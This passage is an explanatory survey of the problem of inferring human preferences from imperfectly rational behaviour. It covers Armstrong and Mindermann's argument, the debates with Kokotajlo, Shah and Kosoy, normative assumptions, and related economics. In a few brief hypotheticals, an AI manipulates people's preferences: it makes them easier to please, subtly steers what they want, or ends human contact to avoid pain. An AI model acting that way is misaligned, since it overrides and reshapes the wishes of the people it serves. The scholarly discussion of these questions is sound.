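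For Proposition 8, the gap can depend on notation. The would-be exerciser's rewards are 1, −2 and 2. Negating them gives −1, 2 and −2, which needs one more minus sign, and changes "ahead" to "behind" in the planner. If a minus sign takes eight bits and the two words take the same number of bits, the prior favours the correct pair by 256 to 1. But for a person whose rewards really were −1, 2 and −2, it would favour the wrong pair by the same ratio. The prior strongly favours one pair in both cases, for a reason unrelated to the person. A language with a built-in command for "maximise" but none for "minimise" would more reliably favour pairs in which the person pursues what they want. That is the right assumption about people, but it comes from the language's designer.

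### The case for Conjecture 9

Armstrong and Mindermann call a pair reasonable if it agrees with human judgements about rationality. They do not define this formally, because a formal definition would come close to solving the whole problem. They give three arguments that any such pair is far from the simplest.

Human irrationality is complicated. In experiments on *anchoring*, people who had just been reminded of the last digits of their social security number offered more for goods if the digits were high. A reasonable pair must include the size of this effect for each person and each kind of purchase, and the reason it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. In effect, it contains the person's regret in every situation they might face, whereas for the degenerate pairs regret is the same small constant everywhere. Armstrong and Mindermann compare judging irrationality to social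 skills, which feel simple to us but are very complex to write as an algorithm.

Another argument is that behaviour alone does not settle many of the judgements people make about it. Psychologists found that Americans and Indians explained the same actions in systematically different ways. People also disagree about the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which common answers violate the standard theory of rational choice. Some participants changed their minds about which answer was rational after hearing an argument for the other side. Even the order of questions can change how people describe their own values. A reasonable pair would therefore contain information about the person judging and the circumstances of the judgement, as well as about the behaviour.

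Finally, people have tried to explain human rationality for thousands of years, but nobody has found a simple procedure that turns behaviour into a sensible pair of planner and reward function. Revealed preference is simple and explicit, but it treats every failure as a choice. Armstrong and Mindermann describe this history as indicative, not as a proof.

### Kokotajlo's reply

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo replied that these arguments would also show that Occam's razor cannot find the laws of physics. Physicists explain the history of the universe by combining initial conditions with laws that determine what happens next. This combination has degenerate versions too. The initial conditions could be an empty void, with a single law that exactly this history occurs, or they could be the entire history, with laws that do nothing.

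Both versions can be built from the true laws and conditions with little added complexity, as in Proposition 7. The three arguments for Conjecture 9 also apply to physics: it is complicated, its laws contain information that the history alone lacks, and physicists have not finished working them out. If the observer settled on the law that this history occurs whatever the conditions, the observer's answers about other possible histories would be absurd. Asked whether publishing nuclear launch codes would have led to a launch, the observer would change the conditions, keep the law, and conclude that everything would have happened as it did. Few philosophers of science would accept that simplicity fails this badly in physics, so Kokotajlo concluded that the argument proves too much.

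He then proposed that the shortest program for generating the policy is the sensible planner applied to the sensible reward function. This hypothesis is consistent with everything Armstrong and Mindermann prove. The degenerate pairs are built from a program for the policy, so if he is right, each would contain the sensible pair plus a wrapper, and a search in order of length would reach the sensible pair first.

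A chess player shows how this could happen. A table of a strong player's moves in every position would be astronomically long, but a program that searches ahead for checkmate might fit on a page. The indifferent pair describes a player who wants nothing and plays whatever a search for checkmate recommends, which is a longer way of saying that the player is trying to checkmate. By contrast, the policy of the person who watches television every evening takes about two bits, far less than the hurdle pair, which needs three rewards, a hurdle and a method for adding up later evenings. Conjecture 9 is true of that example, but only because the behaviour is so simple that stating a goal doesn't shorten its description.

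Kokotajlo's objection to the first argument for the conjecture seems right. The sensible pair can be very complex and still be the simplest one available, because a person's behaviour is also very complex. His answer to the second was that containing more information than the policy does not make a pair more complex than the policy, since every way of generating the policy contains more information than the policy does. Here a standard identity helps to locate the disagreement. Because applying the planner to the reward function yields the policy,

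$$K(p, R) \;\approx\; K(\dot\pi) + K(p, R \mid \dot\pi^*),$$

where $\dot\pi^*$ is the shortest program for the policy, and the last term is the number of further bits needed to specify the pair once one has that program. The first term is, up to a small constant, the minimum for any compatible pair. Conjecture 9 is therefore true if the last term is large. If Kokotajlo's hypothesis is correct, it is small, because the shortest program already contains the planner and the reward function and one need only point to them.

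### Armstrong's and Shah's answers

Armstrong answered that facts about bias are the additional information. The sensible pair implies that anchoring is a bias and that paying more for better-tasting chocolate is not. The policy records both habits but doesn't identify which is a bias. He compared the two kinds of pair to compressed files. One unpacks into a picture and a blank page, and the other into the same picture and a second, detailed one. The second file must be larger unless the second picture can be worked out easily from the first.

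Kokotajlo objected that this assumes what is in dispute, since on his hypothesis the facts about bias follow easily from the shortest program for the policy. Armstrong accepted that this was possible, but said that the derivation would have to be simple, and that the failure to find one so far is evidence that none exists. This evidence is fairly weak, because nobody has the shortest program for a person's behaviour, so nobody has been able to look for a planner inside it.

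The variation in human judgement gives Armstrong better support. Suppose there are 20 independent yes-or-no questions about which of someone's habits are errors. The combinations of answers give about a million pairs for the same behaviour, and at least half of these need at least 19 bits to describe, beyond those needed for the policy. One pair could still be much simpler than the rest, but the observer would have to assume that it is also the one people endorse, even though people do not all endorse the same one.

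Armstrong worried mainly that once two bits of information had ruled out the three degenerate pairs, others almost as degenerate would take their place. Ruling those out would require more information, and by the end the designers would have specified the sensible pair by hand. This argument is persuasive if Conjecture 9 is true, but if the sensible pair is the shortest, the designers have no shorter pairs to rule out.

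He also rejected the analogy with physics. Physicists with unlimited data and computing power could finish their task of predicting what happens, including what would happen under other conditions. An observer with the same resources would know the person's whole policy but would still have to divide it into a planner and a reward function. Kokotajlo replied that physicists, too, must separate laws from conditions to answer questions about what would have happened.

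Another participant in the discussion pointed out a difference that seems more important. Physicists can see how a law of physics works with many inputs, but an observer sees a person's planner applied to only one reward function, the person's own. A new experiment would therefore rule out a law that works only for the actual history, while the observer has no such test for ruling out a planner that works only for the actual reward function.

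Kokotajlo and Armstrong also disagreed about the negated pair. Kokotajlo argued that any theory can be given a pair of changes that cancel out, and that Occam's razor still works in other fields. Armstrong took its success in those fields as evidence that preferences are different. Preferences may differ because a double negation in physics is as harmless as the invisible angels, so nobody needs the razor to exclude it, whereas with preferences it reverses what an assistant should do.

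Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, took a position between the two. He agreed with Kokotajlo that the argument applies to physics, and he doubted that searching for the shortest laws and conditions would produce laws that could answer questions about other possible histories. If it did, he thought, it would be because the universe really does run on a simple law that stays the same whatever the starting point. He would be "astonished" if people had a reward function in their heads that they were trying to maximise and that drove their behaviour. He also expected many pairs to be about as complex as the correct one. With $N$ such pairs, the correct one would have about a $1/N$ chance of being the simplest.

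Kokotajlo replied that theories of similar complexity can still differ in length, and that a search for the shortest would not settle on a modified theory that is longer than the original. This is a good answer if the alternatives are the sensible planner and reward function with something added, but it works less well if they divide the behaviour between the two differently. For example, a chess player who gives up pieces too readily to attack needs a more complicated description than one who plays perfectly. The extra lines could go into the planner, as an error in judging positions, or into the reward function, as a liking for attacking play. Neither program is the other with something added, and there is no obvious reason why the true one should be shorter.

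The exchange leaves Conjecture 9 unproved and Kokotajlo's hypothesis without positive support. Kokotajlo did not believe the hypothesis himself. He suspected that Occam's razor is insufficient, partly because a mature theory of the brain would probably describe many components, and people would then have to debate which of them an AI should serve and which it should improve on. This reason differs from the paper's and makes the answer depend more on how brains work than on a general theorem about simplicity.

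Kokotajlo also gave an example in which simplicity does seem to guide our judgements of motive. A person says they care about the poor but gives little, gives conspicuously and gives to ineffective causes. One can explain each of these as a separate mistake, or suppose that the person wants to look generous. Most people would find the second explanation more convincing because it is simpler. But both explanations assume that the person is trying to get what they want, so the example does not show that simplicity alone could identify someone's motives.

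### Priors that penalise running time

The greedy pair has a short description but runs slowly. To choose among ten actions, the greedy planner has to compute the reward of each one, and each computation runs the person's whole policy, so the pair takes about ten times as long as running the policy once. A *speed prior*, which penalises running time as well as length, might rule out the greedy pair.

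Armstrong and Mindermann consider two versions. If $\ell$ is the combined length of the programs for the planner and the reward function, and $t$ is the time they take to produce the behaviour, the two measures are

$$Kt = \min(\ell + \log t) \qquad \text{and} \qquad KT = \min(\ell + t).$$

Neither affects the indifferent pair, because its planner doesn't use the reward function and so takes no longer than the policy itself. For the greedy and anti-greedy pairs, Armstrong and Mindermann need a further assumption, that a planner can read the reward function's program and not only evaluate it. A slightly modified greedy planner can then detect a program of the form "reward 1 for whatever this policy does" and run the policy once. Otherwise, the greedy pair's complexity would rise by only about 3.3 bits for ten actions under $Kt$. Under $KT$, if the policy takes a million steps, it would rise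 by about nine million, which would eliminate the greedy pair and leave the indifferent pair in place.

Other penalties fail in similar ways. Limiting only the reward function's complexity favours the indifferent pair, which has the simplest reward function, while limiting only the planner's complexity favours the greedy pair. Requiring the two to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs but admits mixtures of them. One such mixture describes a person who acts by reflex on weekdays and, at weekends, wants only to do exactly what they are doing. Armstrong and Mindermann see no reason to think a sensible pair would be simpler than such a mixture.

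Kokotajlo thought that a speed prior was more appropriate for a finite mind. A prior based on length alone can favour bizarre programs, such as one that simulates a simple universe for aeons until its inhabitants happen to write down the person's policy. A speed prior excludes these by penalising running time. But his hypothesis would then have to be that the sensible pair is the best combination of short and fast, and there is no more evidence for this than for the original. Shah was no more optimistic about speed priors than about ordinary ones.

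### Goals that explain success

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of intelligent agents, argues that behaviour can reveal goals after all. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy's 2023 research programme, begins from the same difficulty, that any policy is optimal for a reward function that pays for following it. Kosoy's remedy is to ask how hard it is to do as well as the person does, and to subtract the cost of stating the goal. With the environment taken as known, the score of a reward function $R$ for a policy $\pi$ is

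$$\min_{\pi' :\; V_R^{\pi'} \ge V_R^{\pi}} K(\pi') \;-\; K(R).$$

The first term is the complexity of the simplest policy that earns at least as much of $R$ as the person does. In a variant, Kosoy replaces it with $\log_2(1/q)$, where $q$ is the probability that a randomly chosen policy would do at least as well. A goal scores highly if it is easy to state and few policies achieve it as well as the person does. Suppose one random policy in $2^{40}$ would keep a garden alive through a drought as well as a certain gardener does, and the goal takes 15 bits to state. The score is then 40 − 15 = 25.

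The degenerate reward functions score badly on this test. If the reward is always 0, every policy does equally well, so the first term is close to zero. Stating the reward function "do exactly what this person does" takes about as many bits as stating the policy, so the two terms roughly cancel. The measure also distinguishes a goal from its negative. Almost any random policy would kill the garden more effectively than the gardener does, so that goal scores about −15.

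A "random" policy has to mean one drawn from a simplicity prior. If all policies were equally likely, watching television on 365 evenings would have a probability of $2^{-365}$. The goal of always watching television would take perhaps 10 bits to state, so it would score about 355, and a rock would likewise get a very high score for the goal of staying still. Under a simplicity prior, the policy of always watching television is much more likely, and the score falls to about zero.

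Kosoy's view is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's, although Kosoy presents it as the opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann allow any planner, including one that avoids what the person wants. Kosoy's measure has no separate planner, and attributes to people the goals they achieve unusually well. It therefore assumes that people are competent, which is the kind of assumption about the planner that Armstrong and Mindermann say is necessary. An earlier proposal by Laurent Orseau and colleagues made a more explicit assumption. According to *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), they put a simplicity prior on goals but assumed that the system takes its best action except for a certain share of random errors. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* builds on maximum-entropy IRL methods and provides algorithms that work in small experiments. Kolmogorov complexity could not be used directly there, because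 no program can compute it in general.

Assuming competence causes trouble when a person fails systematically. The evening example has four possible policies. For an unfit person with the would-be exerciser's rewards, three of the four do at least as well as watching television every evening, but only two do with a television lover's rewards. The first term of the score is therefore higher for the television lover, whatever weights we give the four policies. The television lover's rewards are also simpler to state, because exercise has the same value whether the person is fit or unfit. We would therefore infer from the measure that the person likes television, as we would from revealed preference. A richer record of behaviour might help, because few random policies include joining a gym and packing a sports bag every morning.

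The penalty for complex goals can also favour a crude version of what someone wants. The way a person lives may promote a certain chemical state in the brain about as well as it promotes happiness in a fuller sense that excludes keeping brains in vats. If the chemical state is easier to specify, it gets the higher score. The two goals lead to different outcomes only when a powerful assistant begins to pursue one of them.

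Kosoy describes the measure as tentative, and several of its properties are unknown or unfavourable. Kosoy had conjectured that an ideal agent's behaviour almost determines its goal, but withdrew the conjecture as stated after a reader questioned it. The reward that follows an action the agent never takes can be changed while the same behaviour remains optimal. Another reader argued that some very capable agents would get low scores, because the instruction "search for the best way to achieve $R$" is only slightly longer than $R$, so the difference between the two complexities stays small however well the search performs. Kosoy agreed that the point was important and expects a realistic version of the measure to count computing time as well as length.

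The measure has a more basic limitation as a tool for helping imperfect people. Kosoy expects it to identify a person's goal more or less perfectly only as the score grows without bound. In that limit, the person already acts optimally, so an assistant could add nothing. For anyone else, errors in the inferred goal might cancel the benefit of pursuing it more effectively. Kosoy proposes giving the assistant an advantage the person lacks, such as more observations or faster computation, but no theorem yet shows that the advantage would outweigh the errors.

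## The assumptions that must be added, and whether a true reward exists

Kosoy's measure assumes that people are competent, which behaviour alone can't confirm. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind *normative*.

### Choosing between pairs that fit

A normative assumption favours one planner-reward pair over another when both produce the same policy. Armstrong's blog post *Normative assumptions* gives two equivalent ways to apply one. The observer can give the favoured pair a higher prior probability, or raise its probability after seeing certain behaviour. For example, the observer might triple the odds of the hurdle pair against the greedy pair whenever someone sighs on the way to the sofa. Because both pairs predict the sigh, it is evidence for the hurdle pair only under this assumption.

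People seem to infer each other's preferences from imperfectly rational behaviour all the time. If someone renews a gym membership every January and never goes, most of their friends will conclude that they want to exercise and fail to. Almost everyone also agrees that anchoring is a bias and not something people value. Theorem 1 applies to human observers too, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation. A child can learn from its parents what counts as a mistake, but only by assuming that the parents are right.

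Armstrong's later post *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* suggests that the shared assumptions come from empathy, an evolved capacity that people use to model others as beings like themselves. This would explain why friends agree about the gym membership. Their agreement would also be weak evidence that they are right, since they all reached the conclusion in the same way.

### Regret as evidence of a mistake

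One candidate for a normative assumption is that people's feelings and expressions of regret reveal what they wanted. "Regret" here means the ordinary feeling, rather than the value lost by a poor policy. *Normative assumptions* works through an example in which someone has an equal chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone as a gift, and then says either "I'm happy with my gift" or "I'm unhappy with my gift". Four numbers describe the person's rewards:

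- $\alpha$ is the extra reward for getting the sword rather than the phone.
- $\beta$ is the extra reward for saying "happy" rather than "unhappy", whatever the gift.
- $\gamma$ is a further reward for saying "happy" after getting the sword.
- $\delta$ is a further reward for saying "happy" after getting the phone.

The observer at first treats the words as mere sounds. Suppose the person says "happy" after the sword and "unhappy" after the phone. If they are fully rational, saying "happy" must pay after the sword, so $\beta + \gamma \ge 0$, and must not pay after the phone, so $\beta + \delta \le 0$. Together these give

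$$\gamma \ge -\beta \ge \delta.$$

If the person is fully anti-rational, both inequalities are reversed. In either case, the observer learns nothing about $\alpha$, because the person did not choose the gift. After hearing them complain about the phone, the observer still does not know whether they would have preferred the sword.

Assuming that expressed regret is truthful adds the constraint $\alpha \ge 0$, so the person does prefer the sword. But it doesn't rule out the anti-rational planner, which now describes someone who wants the sword, also wants to lie about it, and fails to lie.

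Observing more behaviour can help here. If the person can influence which gift they receive and tries to get the sword, their actions match the preference they expressed. An anti-rational planner could explain this only if it applied to speech and not to the pursuit of gifts. Such a mixed planner takes longer to describe, so a simplicity prior counts against it, and more strongly if the pattern holds across many kinds of decision. A simplicity prior can therefore help identify the person's preferences once a normative assumption has linked some of the behaviour to what they want.

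The assumption is not always true. A person thanking a beloved but formal relative may say they are happy with a gift they dislike, and a reader of the post imagined someone who regrets every choice they make, whose regret would therefore be no evidence of their preferences. The observer needs to know when regret is genuine, but with a long list of exceptions the assumption would lose the advantage of being simple. Armstrong suggests asking people whether they meant it, which requires the further assumption that they answer that question truthfully. He also warns that an AI that relied on regret alone might minimise it, either by giving people what they want or by making them easier to please. He has since described the post as mainly superseded.

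### Looking inside the decision

Another way to choose between pairs is to examine how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a hand of poker. Alice holds two kings, and the shared cards are a king, two tens, a queen and a seven, which gives her a full house. Of the 990 two-card hands Bob could hold, only the other two tens would beat her. But Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice could fold, but she calls, which means she matches his bet and they compare hands.

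Alice may want Bob's money and call because the odds suggest she will win. Or she may want Bob's affection and hope to flatter him by letting him win a large pot, in which case she calls because his confidence suggests she will lose. In this situation the two reward functions are negatives of each other, and Alice acts rationally under both, given what she believes about Bob's cards.

Suppose we could read the program that Alice's mind runs. If she wants money, the program might estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if that chance is above one half. If she wants Bob, the program might estimate her chance of winning from his behaviour and call if that chance is below one half. The two programs give the same answer for this hand, but they seem to show different preferences.

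This works only if the parts of the program mean what their names suggest. If "P_win" in the second program stands for Bob's chance of winning instead of Alice's, the same code describes someone who thinks Bob's confidence is a bluff and calls to win his money. A brain has no labelled variables, so an observer would have to work out what each pattern of activity represents. Philosophers call this the *symbol grounding* problem.

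Armstrong proposes checking what each internal quantity predicts. If a quantity is usually high before hands that Alice wins, it probably represents her chance of winning. The observer must avoid searching through so many complicated combinations of brain activity that one of them fits by accident. Even if the check succeeds, it shows only what Alice believes. If she calls when she expects to lose, she may want to lose, or she may want to win but choose actions that work against that goal. The observer can exclude the second possibility only by assuming that her decision procedure serves her goal.

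In practice, we would watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this would satisfy most people, but point out that we would already be assuming a great deal about how people act on their wants.

### What people say about themselves

In the discussion of Kokotajlo's reply, one participant argued that Armstrong and Mindermann had left out the most obvious evidence. People say things such as "if I was more rational, I would be exercising right now" and "no really, my reward function is not empty". The participant thought these statements are evidence about the planner and the reward function themselves, as well as the policy, and so seem to rule out the degenerate pairs. The theorem might still hold for a mind drawn at random from all possible minds, but for an alien from our own universe, we could use what it said about its values and what we knew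 about how it evolved.

Armstrong replied that a statement is a *speech act*, behaviour that the observer has to interpret like any other. The indifferent planner produces the sentence "my reward function is not empty" by reflex. To treat that sentence as a report, the observer must assume that the person knows what they want and is telling the truth.

The reply is correct, but the assumption it calls for is modest. How much an observer learns from what a person says depends on how candid the observer thinks people are. The observer who thought the person on the sofa had a 9% chance of being a would-be exerciser now hears that person say "I want to exercise". If 90% of would-be exercisers would say this, and 60% of television lovers would too because it sounds better, the probability rises only to 13%. If just 5% of television lovers would say it, the probability rises to 64%.

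Another reader, who had objected that making a sandwich shows a person doesn't want to stab themselves, tried to list sufficient constraints. A good pair should predict what the person does, both halves should be simple, and the reward function on its own should give high values to what the person does and low values to what they don't. This last condition excludes the negated pairs, but it also favours reward functions under which people get what they want. With one example of each action in each state, the television lover's rewards score 6 on this condition and the would-be exerciser's score 2. Armstrong doubted that such constraints would be enough and expected them to look harder the more explicitly anyone stated them.

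In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) suggest a more general assumption, *resource rationality*, which holds that people make good use of limited time and mental effort. Habits, for example, save the effort of planning. The observer can use this principle to predict errors without listing them one by one, and it rules out planners that systematically defeat their owner's aims. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it may avoid the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann found with simplicity.

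The principle doesn't supply the numbers needed to apply it. Switching from television to exercise is worth 6 to an unfit would-be exerciser, so staying on the sofa is resource-rational only if the mental effort of working this out carries a penalty above 6. An observer who thinks a few minutes' reflection carries a smaller penalty will conclude that the person prefers television. Adding a penalty for using willpower could reconcile staying on the sofa with a preference for exercise, but behaviour alone may not distinguish a large willpower penalty from a dislike of exercise. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a more ambitious version that would explain biases as the best use of limited minds in the environment where people evolved. They thought this would be extremely difficult to do, and objected that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's.

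### Armstrong's 2019 research agenda

In 2019 Armstrong published a plan for building a utility function, a single scale that ranks whole outcomes, from what goes on in a person's head. He explained it in the Future of Life Institute interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). The plan rests on the normative assumption that people's preferences lie in their internal models of the world. People can lie about what they want or fail to act on it, but Armstrong takes the option they picture as better to be the one they prefer at that moment.

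He calls the basic unit a *partial preference*. For example, someone going to the cinema would rather take a friend than go alone. Their mental model contains the film, themselves and the friend, and leaves out nearly everything else. The preference compares two situations that differ in one respect, and it has a strength.

Nobody has enough of these thoughts in mind at once to describe everything they want, so the AI would also predict how the person would answer short hypothetical questions. Armstrong allows only questions that don't take people far from their normal state of mind, because long questioning can create new preferences.

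The AI would next group similar partial preferences, extend them to situations the person has not considered, and add them up, weighted by strength. It would be more cautious when combining preferences about the kind of person one wants to be, so that none of them loses too much. It would also account for *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about one's own preferences. Suppose a person prefers television with a strength of 2 when thinking of a restful evening, and exercise with a strength of 1.5 when thinking of being fit. Television wins, but if the person also wishes that passing moods had less influence on them, and this wish halves the strength of the first preference, exercise wins by 1.5 to 1.

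The result depends on how much power the designers give to meta-preferences, and Armstrong accepts that the procedure involves many such choices. He describes the utility function as something the AI constructs, and aims for an adequate one rather than a uniquely correct one. He prefers this to *reflective equilibrium*, in which people revise their preferences until they all fit together. Very simple preferences fit together easily, so he fears that the search for consistency would discard much of what people care about.

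Armstrong thought that contradictions in people's preferences were easier to handle than gaps. For example, if an elected leader starts to act in an authoritarian way, people may not know whether to resist this as tyranny or put up with it until the next election as ordinary democratic politics. They have no preference yet because they have never considered a case like it. He used this to argue for avoiding futures so strange that our moral categories break down.

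A reader raised a similar difficulty about more basic wants. The reader valued positive conscious experiences but could not say whether an arbitrary physical system was having one. Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning could not yet fill in such a gap. He also expected that most people, if a machine told them "this is what you really prefer", would answer "no!" He suggested that the AI might involve people in constructing the account of their preferences, or even subtly steer their preferences towards the result. Steering people's preferences is hard to reconcile with a project meant to find out what they want.

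In 2019 Armstrong gave the plan at least a 10% chance of leading to a safe AI and a 95% chance of producing ideas that would be very useful elsewhere. *Full toy model for preference learning* applied the procedure to a simple agent with contradictory preferences, and the exercise suggested there might be a cleaner way to combine them. *Research projects* then announced two lines of work, one on learning the preferences of irrational agents and the other on what happens to a goal when the concepts that define it stop working.

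The second line of work became Armstrong's main concern. He and Rebecca Gorman founded a company, Aligned AI, to pursue what he called *concept extrapolation*. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he described an AI trained on pictures of smiling people labelled "happy" and unsmiling people labelled "sad", with the labels written on the pictures. The AI then learns to change the writing. Its original goal could now refer to either the faces or the words, and Armstrong wants it to notice this and propose both versions. He cites the move from "all men are created equal" to votes for women as a historical example of good extrapolation. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, a primer that Armstrong co-wrote, argue that AI alignment requires the ability to extrapolate concepts.

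This work addresses the gaps in people's preferences more than the division between planner and reward. The AI in the example starts with labels, and extending "happy" from pictures to people is useful only if whoever chose the labels wanted people to be happy. A reader of *Why I'm co-founding Aligned AI* raised another doubt, pointing out that people extend their values fairly well while they live among others like themselves and benefit from cooperating with them, but that we know little about how well they would do without those constraints.

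### Whether there is anything to find

According to *Normative assumptions*, the added assumptions are part of the definition of a person's reward function, rather than a way for the observer to find one that already exists. A reader pointed out that this takes for granted that there is no prior fact about what the person wants. If there is such a fact, then "regret is usually sincere" is an ordinary hypothesis that could be false.

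Armstrong's *Humans have no values* gives a reason to doubt that such a fact exists. It describes a machine that presses one button, B(0), until an outside observer presses a button X. The machine then presses another button, B(1), until somebody presses X again, and so on. We could say that it wants to press B(0) and that X sometimes makes it malfunction. We could also say that it wants to press B(1) and starts out malfunctioning, or that it wants whatever the last press of X selected. We know the machine's complete program, so there is nothing more to discover about it, but we still can't say which description is right.

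*Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* concludes that having preferences is "not a fact about the world" but an interpretation we choose for some purpose. Armstrong compares this with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*. To predict a chess computer, we can treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and expect it to act accordingly. Dennett's stance is justified if it predicts well. Armstrong's stance is meant to decide what would satisfy the person, and success at prediction can't justify it because all the compatible pairs predict equally well. He writes that a superintelligent AI that could predict and manipulate people perfectly, and still concluded that they were fully rational, "would not be wrong".

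A commenter called Veedrac replied that temperature can be represented on many scales, including ones that give hotter things lower numbers, but some things really are hotter than others. In the same way, he argued, the fact that many reward functions fit a person shows only that we have to choose how to write their preferences down. Veedrac thought it was simply true that he preferred a happy life to one of pure agony. Armstrong answered that a generic outside observer would not attribute any particular preferences to us, and that it was enough for us to have them by our own judgment. Veedrac then asked whether that would still be true of an observer who fully understood conscious experience.

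The question seems a good one. We can tell which end of a temperature scale is hot because heat flows from hotter things to colder ones. Similarly, if pain feels bad and an observer could establish this from the brain, the observer would know which way round a person's preferences go and could rule out the negated pairs. But this wouldn't help the observer choose between the hurdle pair and the greedy pair, since agony is bad under both. A person may also have mixed feelings about exercise that don't add up to a definite number.

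Our sense of discovering what we want also doesn't settle whether a true reward exists. A commenter on *We don't know our own values, but reward bridges the is-ought* points out that someone who tries to learn about their values is treating them as facts, but this doesn't show that such facts exist.

### The economists' inner rational agent

Economists face the same question when they judge whether a policy makes people better off. Revealed preference gives no clear answer if people's choices depend on how the options are presented. In 2009 Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a criterion that doesn't require deciding what people really want. Under it, one option counts as better for a person than another only if they never choose the second when the first is available, however the options are presented.

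Suppose the person on the sofa books an exercise class when asked in the morning, but chooses television when asked in the evening. Under this method, neither option is then better for them than the other. If they choose a good film over a dull one at every time of day, the good film is better for them. The resulting ranking is incomplete, but it requires very few assumptions about the planner.

To draw further conclusions, Bernheim and Rangel allow the economist to discard choices made by someone who misunderstood the options. For example, American visitors to London sometimes look the wrong way before stepping into the road, but this doesn't mean they want a car to hit them. If the economist also discarded the person's choices to watch television in the evening, exercise would count as the better option. But the person understands both options, so discarding those choices requires a normative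 assumption about which of the person's moods to trust.

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argued in 2016 that much of behavioural economics makes a stronger assumption without good evidence. It treats each person as an *inner rational agent* with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts them. The economist tries to remove the distortions and recover the preferences underneath. Infante and colleagues imagine someone in a cafeteria who reasons perfectly and has complete self-control. This person may still feel more like eating cake when it is at the front of the display. The person has made no mistake in reasoning, so correcting mistakes will not reveal a preference that is independent of the display.

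The criticism applies to the hurdle pair, where we assume that the person would exercise if their inertia disappeared. That may be true, but they may also just feel like exercising in the morning and resting in the evening. The criticism is weaker when the person is simply mistaken about a fact. The visitor to London wants to cross the road safely, and we can say so without supposing that they have complete and consistent preferences about everything else.

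### Reasons behind preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and argue that preferences are the wrong target for an AI. A preference is only a ranking of one option above another, without the reasons for it. People usually work out their preferences from reasons and values, such as health, loyalty or beauty, so an AI that doesn't know the reasons will struggle to predict what they would want in a new situation.

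Some values are also hard to compare. Someone may have to choose between staying in a democratic country, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. They may neither prefer one option nor regard the two as equally good. A reward function has to assign each option a number, so it can't represent options that are neither ranked nor equal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three stages. The person evaluates the options by each value separately, weighs the values against each other where they can, and then acts.

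Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that an AI should follow standards that suit its role and that the people affected have agreed on. A personal assistant, for example, should do what a good assistant would do. Such standards would give the AI a reason to respect a person's decision even when it thinks the decision is a mistake. But the AI would still need to infer what people want because, by their own account, judging whether an action is helpful involves estimating the goals of the person being helped.

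### Helping without an exact answer

The best reply to these doubts is that an assistant rarely needs a person's exact reward function. It needs to know which of the available actions would help, and quite different accounts of the person may lead to the same answer.

Suppose an assistant must decide whether to commit the person on the sofa to exercise every evening or leave them with the television. Television has a value of 10 for both the would-be exerciser and the television lover. Exercise has a value of 16 for the would-be exerciser and −20 for the television lover. If $q$ is the probability that the person is a would-be exerciser, committing them to exercise is better on average only if

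$$16q - 20(1 - q) > 10,$$

which means that $q$ must be above 5/6, or about 83%. The observers who disagreed earlier about how likely the hurdle was put this probability at 0%, 9% and 47%. All three should leave the person alone. They would also agree on many smaller services, such as fixing the television or mentioning that the gym has a free trial.

Armstrong's agenda relies on a similar argument. An AI might reason that people dislike pain, that relationships sometimes cause pain, and that it should therefore end all meaningful human contact. This is wrong on almost any reasonable account of what people want, so even a poor approximation of their preferences should be enough to prevent it. In his AXRP interview, he denied that there is a "true essence of human value", but thought that people's values could still be extended in fairly decent ways. On his view, because there is no true answer,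 theory guarantees neither success nor failure.

The reply depends on having a short list of reasonable candidates. Normative assumptions are needed to remove the negated pairs from that list, but they can be much weaker than a full theory of the person. The reply is most convincing for modest and familiar choices, because two accounts that agree about gym trials may disagree sharply about a drug that makes people love exercise.

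## Modelling and learning human errors in practice

A system that infers what people want must assume something about how they make mistakes. Some researchers specify one bias in advance, and others try to learn the whole planning process from examples. Recent work looks for weaker assumptions that still narrow down what a person wants.

### The easy goal inference problem

In a 2015 blog post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described the *easy goal inference problem*. The task is to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a table of what that person would do after any sequence of observations. The problem is easy only in the sense that data and computation are unlimited, and Christiano thought it was wide open. Armstrong and Mindermann later proved that such a table alone is not enough to solve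 it.

Predictive accuracy, the usual standard for choosing between models in machine learning, is little help here because even a perfectly accurate model of a person only allows an AI to imitate them. To do better than the person, the AI has to know which parts of their behaviour to treat as mistakes. Only a model of the mistakes provides this information, so Christiano called it "the main affair". He doubted that it would be any easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour.

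He accepted that simple models of error work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but doubted that they would work for designing a city or running a company. The experiments below all concern narrow domains. Most use simulated people, whose true rewards the experimenters chose and therefore know.

### Modelling one known bias

People offered $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days typically choose the $110. Some of the same people take the $100 when offered $100 now or $110 tomorrow. Someone who discounts exponentially, as in the evening example, never switches like this, because each day of delay reduces the value of a reward by the same proportion. *Hyperbolic discounting* allows the switch. It divides the value of a reward that is $d$ days away by $1 + kd$, where $k$ measures impatience. With $k = 1$, the distant $110 is worth 110/32 ≈ 3.4 and the distant $100 is worth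 100/31 ≈ 3.2. Thirty days later, the $100 is worth 100 and the $110 is worth 55.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmueller and Goodman, 2016) builds this bias into a model of the person and uses the model to infer the person's preferences. It distinguishes *naive* people, who do not foresee that they will change their minds, from *sophisticated* people, who do. In its example, Alice is naive and Beth is sophisticated, and both have to pass a doughnut shop.

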